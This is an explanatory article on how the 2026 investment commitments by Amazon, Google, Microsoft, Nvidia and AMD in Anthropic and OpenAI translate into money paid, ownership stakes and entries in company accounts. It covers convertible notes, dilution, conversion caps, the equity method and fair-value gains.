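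Google also got the right to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock when the lab went public. Google would buy the stock directly from Anthropic in a private placement, at the same price as in the public offering. EconoTimes dates the agreement to March 2026 and reports that the October prospectus described a possible purchase but did not record one.

Any purchase under this option reduces Google's remaining linked financing, just as Amazon's option reduces its facility. The $10 billion is therefore already part of the $40 billion. The option lets Google invest that part earlier, at a time it chooses, without waiting for the revenue targets to be met.

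Google would have paid for that convenience through a higher share price. Anthropic sold its Series H-1 shares in May and June for $589.01 each, which is equivalent to $58.90 after its ten-for-one split in September. By mid-November it had set a range of $70 to $78 for the public offering. At those prices $10 billion buys between 128 million and 143 million shares, compared with about 170 million at the Series H-1 price. Google had no built-in profit, unlike the cloud firm in the example, whose price was fixed.

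#### How much Google has left to pay

Alphabet, Google's parent, reports a $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed "private company" in its 2026 filings, and Cape Fear Advisors matches it to Anthropic. That is $10 billion less than the $30 billion that Google made conditional in April. Google most likely put $10 billion of the conditional money into Anthropic's Series H round, as Amazon did with $5 billion. The round included $15 billion that large cloud providers had promised earlier, so if $5 billion of that was Amazon's, the remaining $10 billion came from one or more of the others.

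If this is right, Google had paid $20 billion of the $40 billion by the time of that filing and had up to $20 billion to go. This is an inference from two figures that fit together, not from a statement by Google. Microsoft, also a large cloud provider, pledged up to $5 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, so part of the $10 billion could be Microsoft's, and the match with Alphabet's figure would then be a coincidence.

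### Amazon and OpenAI: $15 billion at signing and $35 billion later

Two months before its deal with Anthropic, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI on quite different terms. It paid $15 billion in cash for preferred stock in OpenAI's Series C round. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter both companies signed on February 27, commits it to buy $35 billion more of the same stock. Amazon's cash flow statement for the quarter shows a net outflow of $15.4 billion for acquisitions, investments in private companies and similar items, compared with almost nothing a year before.

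The letter sets the later purchase at 50,895,254 shares for $34,999,999,447.98, or $687.69 a share. At the same price, the 21,812,252 shares in the first purchase cost $15.0 billion. Amazon therefore pays the February 2026 price whenever it buys the rest, apart from adjustments for events such as share splits. If OpenAI has gone public by then, Amazon gets publicly traded stock at the same effective price.

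Three events can lead to a purchase.

| Event | How much Amazon buys | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon decides to buy before a listing | As much as it likes | Sixth business day after its notice; OpenAI can usually add up to 20 business days for regulatory reasons |
| OpenAI reaches the milestones in the letter | Everything left | Five business days after OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI prepares to list its shares | Everything left | Four weeks after OpenAI's notice, or five business days after it publicly files a prospectus, whichever is later |

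Amazon's commitment is also an option, because the price is fixed and Amazon can buy early. If investors come to value OpenAI's shares at twice the Series C price, Amazon can pay $35 billion for stock worth $70 billion on any date it chooses. It can buy even after OpenAI has agreed to sell itself to another company, as long as the purchase closes at least two business days before the sale does. Amazon has no duty to buy in that situation, so it could take the shares if the buyer's offer was high and keep its money if the offer was low.

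Amazon would lose money if OpenAI listed at a price well below $687.69, because a listing obliges Amazon to buy at that price. The letter slightly reduces this risk. If OpenAI issues new stock at a low price and compensates existing Series C holders for it, the shares Amazon has not yet bought get the same adjustment.

Amazon also has a reason to wait, because the price does not rise with time and its free cash flow, the money left after spending on buildings and equipment, was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Amazon (2026). It held $143.1 billion of cash and marketable securities in March, so it could pay if it had to. But Amazon is borrowing to build data centres, and it gains little by paying $35 billion early unless it expects to lose the right to buy.

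#### What could stop the payment

Before any purchase, OpenAI's earlier statements about itself must still be true in the important respects, and its chief executive or finance chief must sign a certificate confirming this. Regulators must have given the approvals the letter requires. OpenAI must not be in bankruptcy or have agreed to sell itself. Amazon can waive conditions that protect it. A Delaware court decides any disputes over these terms, without a jury.

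The companies blacked out several of the most important conditions: the definition of the milestones that require Amazon to pay, the nature of the "Specified Event" that can hold up a payment, and two conditions about the commercial agreements between the firms. Amazon gives the standard reason that the missing information is confidential and not material. This is plausible for Amazon, which had total assets of $916.6 billion. But $35 billion is more than twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so the conditions for receiving it matter to anyone judging the lab's finances.

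Of the events that oblige Amazon to pay OpenAI, outsiders can watch for only one, a stock market listing. OpenAI must tell Amazon at least six weeks before it expects to go public, and Amazon then normally pays before the shares start trading. By contrast, a listing by Anthropic does not oblige Amazon to pay anything under their deal, and it starts the countdown to the facility's expiry.

Amazon's commitment to invest in OpenAI ends on December 31, 2028 at the latest. It also ends if a "Specified Event" begins before a listing and is still going on 12 months after it, or if the two firms' joint collaboration agreement ends. Under that agreement, OpenAI's models are available on Amazon's cloud. Because the investment depends on the agreement, OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the commercial partnership going until Amazon has paid. The partnership looked healthy in October 2026, when Amazon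 announced new cloud agreements with OpenAI and a service for running AI agents that uses OpenAI's technology.

Within these limits, the promise is strong. The buyer named in the letter is a Nevada subsidiary that might own very little, but Amazon itself guarantees the payment. If the conditions are met and Amazon refuses to pay, OpenAI can ask the court to order the purchase. OpenAI can also claim money, generally up to the unpaid part of the $35 billion. Nvidia's letter of intent gave OpenAI no comparable claim to the $100 billion.

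By March 31, 2026, Amazon had paid $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, or 30%, and $35 billion was outstanding. If OpenAI neither reached the secret milestones nor listed its shares by the end of 2028, and Amazon chose not to invest the rest anyway, its investment would remain at the initial $15 billion.

### Adding up the announcements

In May 2026, a month after the Amazon and Google announcements, Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion. The many investors included the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, $15 billion of the round, almost a quarter, was "previously committed hyperscaler capital", meaning money the largest cloud providers had already promised.

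By coincidence, the two April announcements also add up to $65 billion. Anyone who adds them to the round counts $15 billion twice.

| Announcement | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion |
| Google, April 2026 | Up to $40 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion |
| Simple sum | $130 billion |
| Less earlier promises included in Series H | −$15 billion |
| Total without the double count | Up to $115 billion |

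Amazon paid its $5 billion once, but the payment was part of both the "up to $20 billion" announced in April and the $65 billion announced in May. Neither announcement was wrong, but adding them together counts the $5 billion twice. Amazon's accounts avoid this by lowering the facility to $15 billion. If some of the $15 billion was Microsoft's, the overlap with the April announcements is smaller, and the rest overlaps with Microsoft's pledge from November 2025.

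The corrected total still includes money that has not been paid. Amazon and Google paid a combined $15 billion in April and Series H brought in $65 billion, so Anthropic would have received about $80 billion. The other $35 billion would be the $15 billion left on Amazon's facility and the $20 billion that Alphabet reports. But if the Google money in Series H was the $10 billion that Google had promised to pay immediately, Anthropic had received $70 billion and could expect up to $45 billion more. Alphabet's $20 billion figure fits the first reading better.

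Press reports often use the full total as if the investor had already paid it. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* described the April deal as following "a near-identical $50 billion investment in OpenAI", but Amazon had paid $15 billion of the $50 billion at the time. The deals also had different terms. OpenAI could in some cases require Amazon to invest the rest at a fixed price, while Anthropic could draw only the money that Amazon's deliveries had released.

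Fortune reported Google's $10 billion and $30 billion separately. But it wrote that Microsoft and Nvidia had "committed $5 billion and $10 billion" to Anthropic, when the original announcement had said "up to" for both amounts.

Other reports label these amounts correctly. The EconoTimes headline on Amazon's accounts has "$18 Billion Invested", which is the amount paid. Augment gives $33 billion for the same holding, but calls it a "cumulative commitment" of "up to" that sum and says it includes parts that depend on milestones. A reader who saw the two figures without those labels might think Amazon had invested another $15 billion in between.

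## How money paid in becomes a share of the company

In July 2026 the chip designer AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the lab received and installed AMD's chips. AMD paid $2.5 billion on November 20, when Anthropic completed its stock market listing, and got 30.1 million shares, about 0.23% of the company. The other $2.5 billion still depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and AMD has received no shares for it.

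A lab issues shares or a convertible note in return for money, so an investor that has promised money but not paid it owns nothing yet and would get no part of the price if the lab were sold. It may have a valuable right, such as Amazon's right to buy OpenAI stock at the February 2026 price, but it has to pay to turn that right into a stake.

### Calculating a stake

When an investor buys new shares, its stake is

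new stake = money paid ÷ post-money valuation.

Suppose a lab has 10 billion shares and a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, so each share costs $35. An investor that pays $10 billion gets about 286 million new shares. The lab now has 10.286 billion shares, and the investor owns 2.8% of them. Dividing the $10 billion investment by the post-money valuation of $360 billion gives the same percentage.

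The 2.8% figure holds only if nobody else invests at the same time. If other investors add $20 billion in the same round, the post-money valuation is $380 billion and the $10 billion buys 2.6%. Press reports often give a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money. The omission matters little in a small round but a lot when a lab raises $65 billion at once.

In Anthropic's Series H round, $10 billion bought about 1% of the company at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. At a post-money valuation of $350 billion, the same sum would buy about 2.9%.

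The percentage also depends on which shares people count. Series H investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which at a $965 billion valuation implies about 16.4 billion shares. Anthropic had only 13.2 billion shares in existence even after its listing. Valuations in private rounds usually include shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options or holders of convertible notes. Percentages in a listing prospectus usually leave most of these out, so an investor's stake can look larger there.

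### Why the date of payment matters

The invented cloud firm from earlier announced an investment of "up to $10 billion" and paid $2 billion of it at a pre-money valuation of $18 billion. If it pays the current price each time and nobody else invests, its final stake depends heavily on when it pays the other $8 billion.

| When the firm pays the other $8 billion | Stake from the first $2 billion | Stake from the other $8 billion | Total |
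| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At signing, with the first payment | 7.1% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Later, at $60 billion pre-money | 8.8% | 11.8% | 20.6% |
| Much later, at $300 billion pre-money | 9.7% | 2.6% | 12.3% |
| Never | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The headline total is the same in all four cases. In the third, the firm pays 80% of its money for about a fifth of its stake.

Google's investment in Anthropic followed a similar pattern. Before the listing, Google had paid about $23 billion and held about 1.65 billion shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing, it used its option to buy $10 billion more at the public price of $83 a share and got 120 million shares. This last payment was 30% of Google's total investment but bought less than 7% of its shares. Without it, Google would have owned about 12.6% of Anthropic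 instead of 13.4%.

Zinner reports that the purchase cut Google's remaining conditional financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google would have had $20 billion left if it had put $10 billion of its April pledge into Series H, which now looks much more likely.

Nvidia also paid $10 billion at the listing, for 0.91% of Anthropic. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors infers a link between this purchase and Nvidia's November 2025 pledge of up to $10 billion, but Nvidia may have bought other Anthropic shares in between. If the newsletter is right, Nvidia waited a year to pay and got a much smaller stake than the 2.8% that $10 billion buys at a $350 billion valuation. The gap is wider on a like-for-like count, which includes possible future shares and puts Nvidia's purchase at about 0.7%.

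### Stakes that begin as loans

The number of shares a lender gets from a convertible note is the amount lent divided by the conversion price. The contract may set that price in advance or tie it to a later funding round. Amazon's early Anthropic notes convert at fixed prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

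At the time of the listing, Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, the amount originally lent. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that they convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. The $5 billion Amazon paid in the Series H round bought about 85 million shares at $58.90 each. The notes therefore give Amazon more than 20 times as many shares for about a quarter more money.

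When the conversion price is fixed, a rise in the share price doesn't change the number of shares an investor receives. Amazon's notes could be converted into 1.84 billion shares both at $74 a share, the middle of the price range that Anthropic first proposed, and at the final price of $83. The seven suppliers that bought stock alongside the public offering had instead agreed to spend a fixed $26.0 billion, so they received 313 million shares at $83 rather than the 351 million they would have received at $74.

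Until the notes convert, the lender has no definite percentage of the company, which makes its stake hard for outsiders to estimate. Fortune noted in June 2026 that Amazon did not disclose its percentage of Anthropic. By then, some of Amazon's notes had become preferred stock after Anthropic's Series G round, but most of its eventual shares were still unconverted notes.

### Dilution and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

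An investor's percentage of a company falls when the company issues shares to others, even if the investor sells nothing. This is called dilution. After the company raises money, the investor's new percentage is the old one multiplied by the pre-money valuation and divided by the post-money valuation.

Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI has shrunk. Before October 2025, Microsoft held a right to part of the profits of OpenAI's for-profit arm, up to a limit, rather than ordinary shares. Its percentage stake could be worked out only by assuming that this right had been converted into shares. When OpenAI reorganised that month, Microsoft announced that it had held 32.5% on this basis, leaving out the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The reorganisation replaced the profit right with shares in the new company. Microsoft put its new stake at roughly 27% of all shares, including those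 of employees, other investors and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and valued it at about $135 billion.

The 32.5% figure for Microsoft's stake leaves out shares that the 27% figure includes, so the 5.5-point difference does not show that Microsoft gave up that much in the negotiations. If the funding rounds explain the whole difference, their investors had received about 17% of the company, and every earlier shareholder's percentage fell in proportion.

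OpenAI's 2026 funding round diluted Microsoft again. OpenAI announced in March that the round had raised $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which implies a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. That would reduce Microsoft's 27% stake to about 23.1%. The stake would be somewhat higher if Microsoft bought shares in the round, and lower if OpenAI had issued more stock to employees since October.

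The $122 billion committed to OpenAI includes $35 billion that Amazon has promised but not yet paid, and OpenAI has issued no shares for that money. Without it, the same calculation puts Microsoft's stake at about 24.1%, so roughly one percentage point of the stake depends on whether Amazon completes its investment. The stake depends in the same way on any other investor that pays in instalments.

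Dilution does not necessarily reduce the value of an investor's stake. At the pre-money valuation, 27% of OpenAI was worth $197 billion, and 23.1% was worth the same after the round. Microsoft would own a smaller percentage of a company that also had the new investors' cash. Dilution would reduce the value of its stake only if OpenAI sold the new shares for less than they were worth, which could happen under Amazon's fixed-price contract.

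### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

In its amended listing documents in November 2026, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%. Those projections assumed a price of $74 a share (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). They are now out of date because the company listed at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

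In the final prospectus, Amazon's stake is 14.6% and Google's is 13.4%. Google's stake fell more because its $10 billion bought 120 million shares instead of the 135 million it would have bought at $74. Anthropic also decided to sell more shares to the public than first planned, which diluted both stakes.

Even the final prospectus gives percentages that are slightly too high for the two stakes, because they leave out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the offering had an option to buy. The banks bought all of them, which leaves Amazon with about 14.5% and Google with about 13.3%.

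The share counts that Cape Fear Advisors took from the prospectus show how far the answer depends on the definition.

| Shares counted | Total shares | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing shares, without those in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 12.4 billion | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Existing shares, as in the final prospectus | 13.2 billion | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| The same, plus the banks' extra shares | 13.4 billion | 14.5% | 13.3% |
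| As in the final prospectus, plus all of Amazon's remaining notes | 14.8 billion | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| Every share Anthropic may have to issue under its current plans and contracts | 18.1 billion | 19.2% | 9.8% |

The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic, so accountants do not treat its shares as outstanding, although they legally exist. Press reports valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the listing, which is $83 multiplied by the 18.1 billion shares in the last row. Counting only the shares that already exist gives $1.1 trillion at the same price.

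The combined figure of "nearly 30%" in several headlines fairly describes the shares of Anthropic that Amazon and Google own now, but it leaves out 1.55 billion shares that Amazon can still get from its notes. With those included, Amazon would have about 3.48 billion shares for the $18 billion it has paid, or about $5 each. Google has paid $33 billion for 1.77 billion shares, or about $19 each. Amazon's price per share is lower because it made its largest investment when Anthropic was worth far less.

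### The 12% cap on Amazon's notes

When Anthropic published its contracts in October, Rijo reported that Amazon "caps its stake at 12%". That seems to contradict Anthropic's projection of 14.7% three weeks later and Amazon's eventual stake of 14.6%.

Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake stays at or below a 12% cap. At the listing, notes converted into 293 million shares, and Amazon's preferred stock became Class N shares as well. The remaining notes, which represent 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes", which Anthropic will convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

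The contract most likely measures the 12% cap against a larger number of shares than the prospectus uses. On the prospectus's count, Amazon would have been over the limit at 14.6%, and none of the 293 million shares should have converted. If Amazon converted as much as it was allowed to, its 1.94 billion shares were 12% of about 16.1 billion. That total lies between the 13.2 billion shares that exist and the 18.1 billion that may eventually exist, and is close to the 16.4 billion implied by the Series H valuation. A count that includes many of the employees' future shares would fit. Alternatively, the contract may ignore some of Amazon's own shares when applying the cap. Under either explanation, Amazon can own 14.6% of the existing shares and still comply with the cap.

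The cap delays Amazon's conversion of its notes into shares but does not cancel its right to convert. Amazon can convert more when Anthropic issues stock to others or when Amazon sells some of its own. Anthropic's routine share grants to employees could therefore let Amazon convert a little more each quarter. These conversions would be a second source of dilution for anyone who buys Anthropic shares now. If all the notes converted, every other holder's percentage would fall by about a tenth.

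Amazon also seems to have chosen to keep the cap. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the final prospectus: "Amazon has elected not to waive it". Since Amazon can lift the cap whenever it likes, it probably keeps it for its own benefit, perhaps to hold its reported stake below a level that would attract more regulatory attention. Lifting the cap at the listing would have raised Amazon's stake to 23.6%.

Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by their due date. At the current share price, that would be far worse for Amazon than conversion, since the remaining notes represent roughly $5 billion of lending but $128 billion of stock. Amazon could presumably waive the cap before then. The notes would also protect Amazon if Anthropic's share price collapsed, because they convert at the lowest of the fixed price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. Below about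 $3.37 a share, Amazon would get more shares.

Google's stake is also capped, at 14.99%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. EconoTimes reports that Google's purchase agreement allowed for a smaller share purchase, with a note for the remaining money, if the full $10 billion would have taken Google over an ownership threshold. Google bought the full amount. If it also invests its last $10 billion at $83 a share, it will own about 14.1% of the existing shares. Counting shares the same way, and if Google pays the market price, the cap would stop it from taking all of that $10 billion in stock only if Anthropic's share price fell below about $37.

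## How the holdings and promises appear in company accounts

Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and carries that stake in its accounts at no more than $12 billion. The stake would be worth more than $200 billion at the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI's investors agreed to in March. Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic's existing shares, along with its remaining notes, and carried the whole holding at $238.7 billion in September 2026. The two accounting values differ so much mainly because the companies use different accounting methods.

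### Where to find each sum

A listed US company publishes accounts every quarter. The balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on one date. The income statement covers its revenue, costs and profit over a period, and the cash flow statement covers the money it received and paid out. Notes explain these figures and add others.

When the hypothetical cloud firm from earlier pays its first $2 billion, its balance sheet has $2 billion less cash and $2 billion more in investments. The $8 billion it may invest later normally stays off the balance sheet, because the firm owes that money only if the lab meets the conditions.

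| Sum | Where to find it | Example from Amazon's accounts for March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid-in amount | Cash flow statement, mixed with other investments; sometimes a note gives the total | $8.0 billion for Anthropic's notes |
| Carrying value | Balance sheet, often within a broad line such as "Other assets" | $74.2 billion for Anthropic |
| Unpaid commitment | A note | $35.0 billion for OpenAI |
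| Lab's purchase commitment | A note on future business from customers | About $364 billion from all customers |

Investment promises can be hard to find even in the notes. In its first-quarter report, Amazon (2026) has a table of its main contractual commitments, such as debt, leases and energy contracts, which total $569.3 billion. The table has no row for investments. The row for "other commitments" totals only $18.8 billion, too little to include the $35 billion promised to OpenAI, and Amazon's description of its purchase obligations mentions energy, media, equipment and software but no shares. The promise to OpenAI and the $20 billion facility for Anthropic appear in a different note.

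#### What companies must disclose

Amazon considers itself to have a "variable interest" in Anthropic and OpenAI, which means roughly that it shares in their gains and losses through something other than ordinary voting control. If Amazon had both the power to direct a lab's most important activities and a significant share of its results, it would have to add all of the lab's revenue, costs and debts to its own accounts. Amazon concluded that it does not have both, but it must still disclose how much it could lose.

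Amazon says its maximum loss is generally the carrying value of its investments plus any future funding commitments. At the end of March 2026 that was $124.2 billion, made up of $74.2 billion for Anthropic, $15.0 billion for its OpenAI shares and $35.0 billion it had promised to OpenAI. Amazon had paid only $23 billion of the total in cash. Another $66.2 billion was an unrealized increase in the estimated value of its Anthropic holding.

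US companies must also tell the securities regulator promptly when they sign an important contract outside their ordinary business. This rule does not cover non-binding letters of intent like the one between Nvidia and OpenAI.

Companies can leave out a great deal because most of these rules apply only to "material" information, meaning facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. Microsoft's pledge of up to $5 billion to Anthropic is 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue for the year to June 2026. Microsoft reports every quarter how much it has paid in to OpenAI, but not to Anthropic. Investors also rarely have to publish a payment schedule, the targets that release an instalment, or the exact percentage they own of a private company.

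### The equity method: Microsoft and OpenAI

A company generally uses the equity method when it has significant influence over another company but does not control it. Accountants usually presume such influence at 20% or more of the votes. The investor first records the holding at the price it paid. It then adds its share of the other company's profits to the holding, or subtracts its share of the losses, and records the same amount as a gain or loss of its own.

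Suppose a cloud firm pays $5 billion for 25% of a new lab. After the deal, the lab has $20 billion in net assets (what it owns minus what it owes). It loses $4 billion in its first year, then raises $20 billion from other investors at a pre-money valuation of $60 billion. The cloud firm doesn't take part, so its stake falls from 25% to 18.75%.

| Event | Holding, equity method | Gain or loss | Holding, market price | Gain or loss |
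| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm pays $5 billion | $5.0 billion | None | $5.0 billion | None |
| Lab loses $4 billion | $4.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | $5.0 billion | None |
| Others invest $20 billion | $6.75 billion | +$2.75 billion | $15.0 billion | +$10.0 billion |

The $2.75 billion in the last row is a *dilution gain*. The firm's share of net assets rose from $4 billion (25% of $16 billion) before the round to $6.75 billion (18.75% of $36 billion) after it, because the new investors paid a high price for their shares. The firm sold nothing and received no money.

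This happened to Microsoft on a larger scale. Its investments in OpenAI reduced its pre-tax income by $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, because it recorded a share of OpenAI's losses. In fiscal 2026, which ended in June 2026, they added $6.5 billion, which Microsoft attributes mainly to the dilution gain from OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation. Microsoft's percentage stake fell again when OpenAI raised more money, and by June 2026 Microsoft put it at about 25%. That is slightly more than the 23% to 24% implied by the terms of OpenAI's March round, perhaps because OpenAI had not yet issued shares for all the money investors had promised.

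Microsoft's OpenAI investments added $5.0 billion after tax to its net income in fiscal 2026, compared with a $3.6 billion reduction the year before (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft therefore also publishes profit figures that exclude them. Its net income rose 31% to $133.7 billion, or 22% excluding OpenAI. The lower figure better reflects how Microsoft's own business did, since the reorganisation was unlikely to bring a similar gain every year.

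#### Why Microsoft's share of the losses is hard to interpret

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using a version of the equity method called *hypothetical liquidation at book value*. Each period, Microsoft works out what it would receive if OpenAI sold everything at book value, paid its debts and divided the rest among its owners according to their rights. The change in that amount is Microsoft's gain or loss. Microsoft uses this method instead of taking 25% of OpenAI's profit or loss because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of the company.

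Suppose the cloud firm in the table had the right to get its $5 billion back before the other owners received anything. After the lab's $4 billion loss, $16 billion would remain, so the firm could collect its $5 billion in full and might record no loss. Anyone who estimated the lab's loss by dividing the firm's recorded loss by its 25% stake would then wrongly conclude that the lab had lost nothing.

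Estimates of OpenAI's losses based on Microsoft's accounts are uncertain because they depend on liquidation rights that outsiders cannot fully see. The $11.5 billion loss for a single quarter that Windows Central reported in 2025 may still be close. Microsoft can also record an investment's results up to three months late when it doesn't get the information in time.

Microsoft's equity-method holdings, including OpenAI and any others, had a book value of $12.0 billion in June 2026, up from $6.0 billion a year earlier. The total is close to the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid OpenAI, but this is a coincidence, because years of losses had lowered the book value and the dilution gain raised it again. Book value is a very poor guide to what Microsoft could get for its shares.

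The equity method makes OpenAI a "related party" of Microsoft, so Microsoft reports its $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI and the $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed it at the end of June. Amazon does not use the equity method for Anthropic. In its note on the holding, Amazon mentions a commercial arrangement for cloud services but does not give the revenue from it.

### Fair value: how $8 billion became $74 billion

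*Fair value* is the price a seller would receive for an asset in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. Accountants sort the evidence for it into three levels. Level 1 is a quoted price for the same asset, such as a share's price on a stock exchange. Level 2 uses prices of similar assets and other market data. Level 3 relies on the company's own assumptions. Amazon's holding in Anthropic has been classified as Level 3 because Anthropic's notes and preferred stock did not trade on an exchange.

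Amazon applies different rules to the two parts of the holding:

- It estimates the fair value of the notes anew each quarter, taking account of their conversion terms, recent share sales, the likely timing of a listing, "anticipated securities offerings" and a discount because it cannot easily sell them. Changes go into *other comprehensive income*, a category that accountants keep separate from profit.
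- It leaves the preferred stock at its last recorded value until Anthropic sells similar shares at a different price, or until there are signs that the stock has lost value. Changes go straight into profit. Strictly, this is cost adjusted for observed prices, which can lag well behind fair value.

Amazon had paid $8.0 billion for Anthropic notes and converted some of them into preferred stock. On March 31, 2026, it carried the notes at $42.2 billion and the preferred stock at $32.0 billion, or $74.2 billion in all. Nolan says the total reflected Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, which valued the lab at $380 billion.

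The movements during that quarter follow from Amazon's figures:

| | Notes | Preferred stock | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 31, 2025 | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $60.6 billion |
| Notes converted into stock | −$4.9 billion | +$4.9 billion | None |
| Rise in estimated value | +$1.3 billion | +$12.3 billion | +$13.6 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion | $74.2 billion |

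The notes barely rose in value, while the preferred stock gained $12.3 billion. Amazon had most likely allowed for the coming funding round when it valued the notes in December, but it could not raise the value of the preferred stock to reflect the round until the round took place.

Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion from Anthropic for the quarter, although the value of its holding rose by only $13.6 billion. The reported gain includes $4.5 billion on the converted notes, most of which had built up in earlier quarters. That increase was recorded in other comprehensive income until the conversion moved it into profit. The reported gain also leaves out a $1.3 billion rise in the value of the notes during the quarter.

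Amazon's total gain since 2023 was $66.2 billion, the difference between $74.2 billion and $8.0 billion. Amazon had recorded about $29.6 billion of this in profit, in the first and third quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and another $36.3 billion was still in other comprehensive income. The remaining $0.3 billion may be rounding or smaller adjustments.

#### Why the promised money is in neither figure

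The $8.0 billion is what Amazon had paid, and the $74.2 billion is the value of the notes and shares it owned, so neither figure includes promised money. Amazon signed its April deal with Anthropic after the quarter ended, so it described the deal in a note and left the March figures unchanged. The $5 billion it paid immediately was recorded in the next quarter's accounts, where it increased both the total paid and the carrying value.

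Amazon's fixed-price commitment to OpenAI is a partial exception, because the right to buy at that price gains value if the stock rises. Amazon accounts for the commitment together with the OpenAI shares it owns, and adjusts for observed price changes. A later report could therefore include a gain on shares that Amazon has not paid for.

Amazon's accounts showed no sign of a gain on its OpenAI shares in March 2026. It carried $48.1 billion of stock in private companies of this kind. Anthropic made up $32.0 billion of that and the OpenAI shares cost $15.0 billion, which leaves only $1.1 billion for everything else.

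### The gains of 2026

Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026 produced much larger gains. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic, which was almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. Net income more than tripled, from $18.2 billion to $62.6 billion, while operating income rose 43%.

Most of the $53.4 billion gain came from revaluing the preferred stock in the second quarter. The stock's carrying value rose from $32.0 billion in March to $92.5 billion in September. Amazon's new purchases account for $10 billion of the increase and a third-quarter adjustment for only $39 million, which leaves about $50 billion from the revaluation.

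Over the same six months, the value of the notes rose by $104 billion, from $42.2 billion to $146.2 billion. That was nearly twice the gain in the headlines, and it never entered Amazon's profit. New lending can explain little or none of the increase, since Amazon's remaining notes had a principal of only $6.2 billion at the listing.

Such gains are uneven. In the next quarter, Amazon reported that its net income fell to $20.7 billion from $21.2 billion a year earlier, although its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. The year-earlier quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain from Anthropic, and this one had almost none.

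Amazon's profit could jump again in the fourth quarter. At the November listing, some of its notes, which had cost roughly $1 billion, converted into 293 million shares worth $24.3 billion at the listing price of $83. If Amazon treats this conversion like the earlier ones, about $23 billion will move into its profit. Amazon also had about 1.64 billion shares from its preferred stock, carried at $56.40 each in September. Revaluing those at $83 would add roughly $44 billion. The actual amounts will depend on the market price at the end of December and on any discount Amazon applies.

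#### Microsoft's gain on Anthropic

Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its investment in Anthropic in the quarter ended June 2026. It does not have enough influence over Anthropic to use the equity method, so it most likely uses the same rule Amazon uses for its preferred stock. Microsoft's profit figures that exclude OpenAI still include this gain, though Microsoft listed it separately among the quarter's unusual items.

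Microsoft had probably paid about half of its $5 billion pledge to Anthropic before the Series H round, judging by its $3.2 billion gain. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion after its February round to $900 billion before the new money in May, so earlier shares became worth roughly 2.4 times as much. A holding that gained $3.2 billion at that rate had been worth about $2.3 billion, while a full $5 billion investment would have gained nearly $7 billion. Microsoft may have paid the rest in or after the Series H round, when new shares would have produced no immediate gain.

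### Why the gains are not cash

Amazon's $53.4 billion gain came from revaluing Anthropic shares it already owned, and it brought in no cash. Anthropic had sold new shares to investors, and Amazon applied the price they paid to its own shares. The cash flow statement starts with net income and subtracts non-cash gains like this one. Over the 12 months to June 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was negative $7.6 billion, despite the record profit.

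Companies nevertheless record tax on these gains. Amazon's tax provision for the first half of 2026 included a net $15.9 billion, mostly from revaluing its Anthropic holding. In its quarterly report for March 2026, Microsoft (2026) attributes part of the rise in its tax rate, from 18% to 20% over nine months, to *deferred tax* on the OpenAI dilution gain. Deferred tax is tax that a company expects to pay later, typically when it sells the holding.

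Amazon could turn some of its paper gains on Anthropic into cash by selling shares, once any restrictions on sales end, or by borrowing against them. But a sale large enough to raise tens of billions of dollars would probably push down the price, and the carrying value does not allow for this. Amazon also cannot expect these gains to recur as it can with cloud revenue. If Anthropic's share price fell, Amazon would have to record losses in the same way.

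### The same price rise in the labs' accounts

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. About 90% of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from changes in the estimated value of its convertible notes and similar contracts, as EconoTimes reports from the prospectus. The similar contracts included simple agreements for future equity (SAFEs), under which an investor pays now for shares that the lab will issue later.

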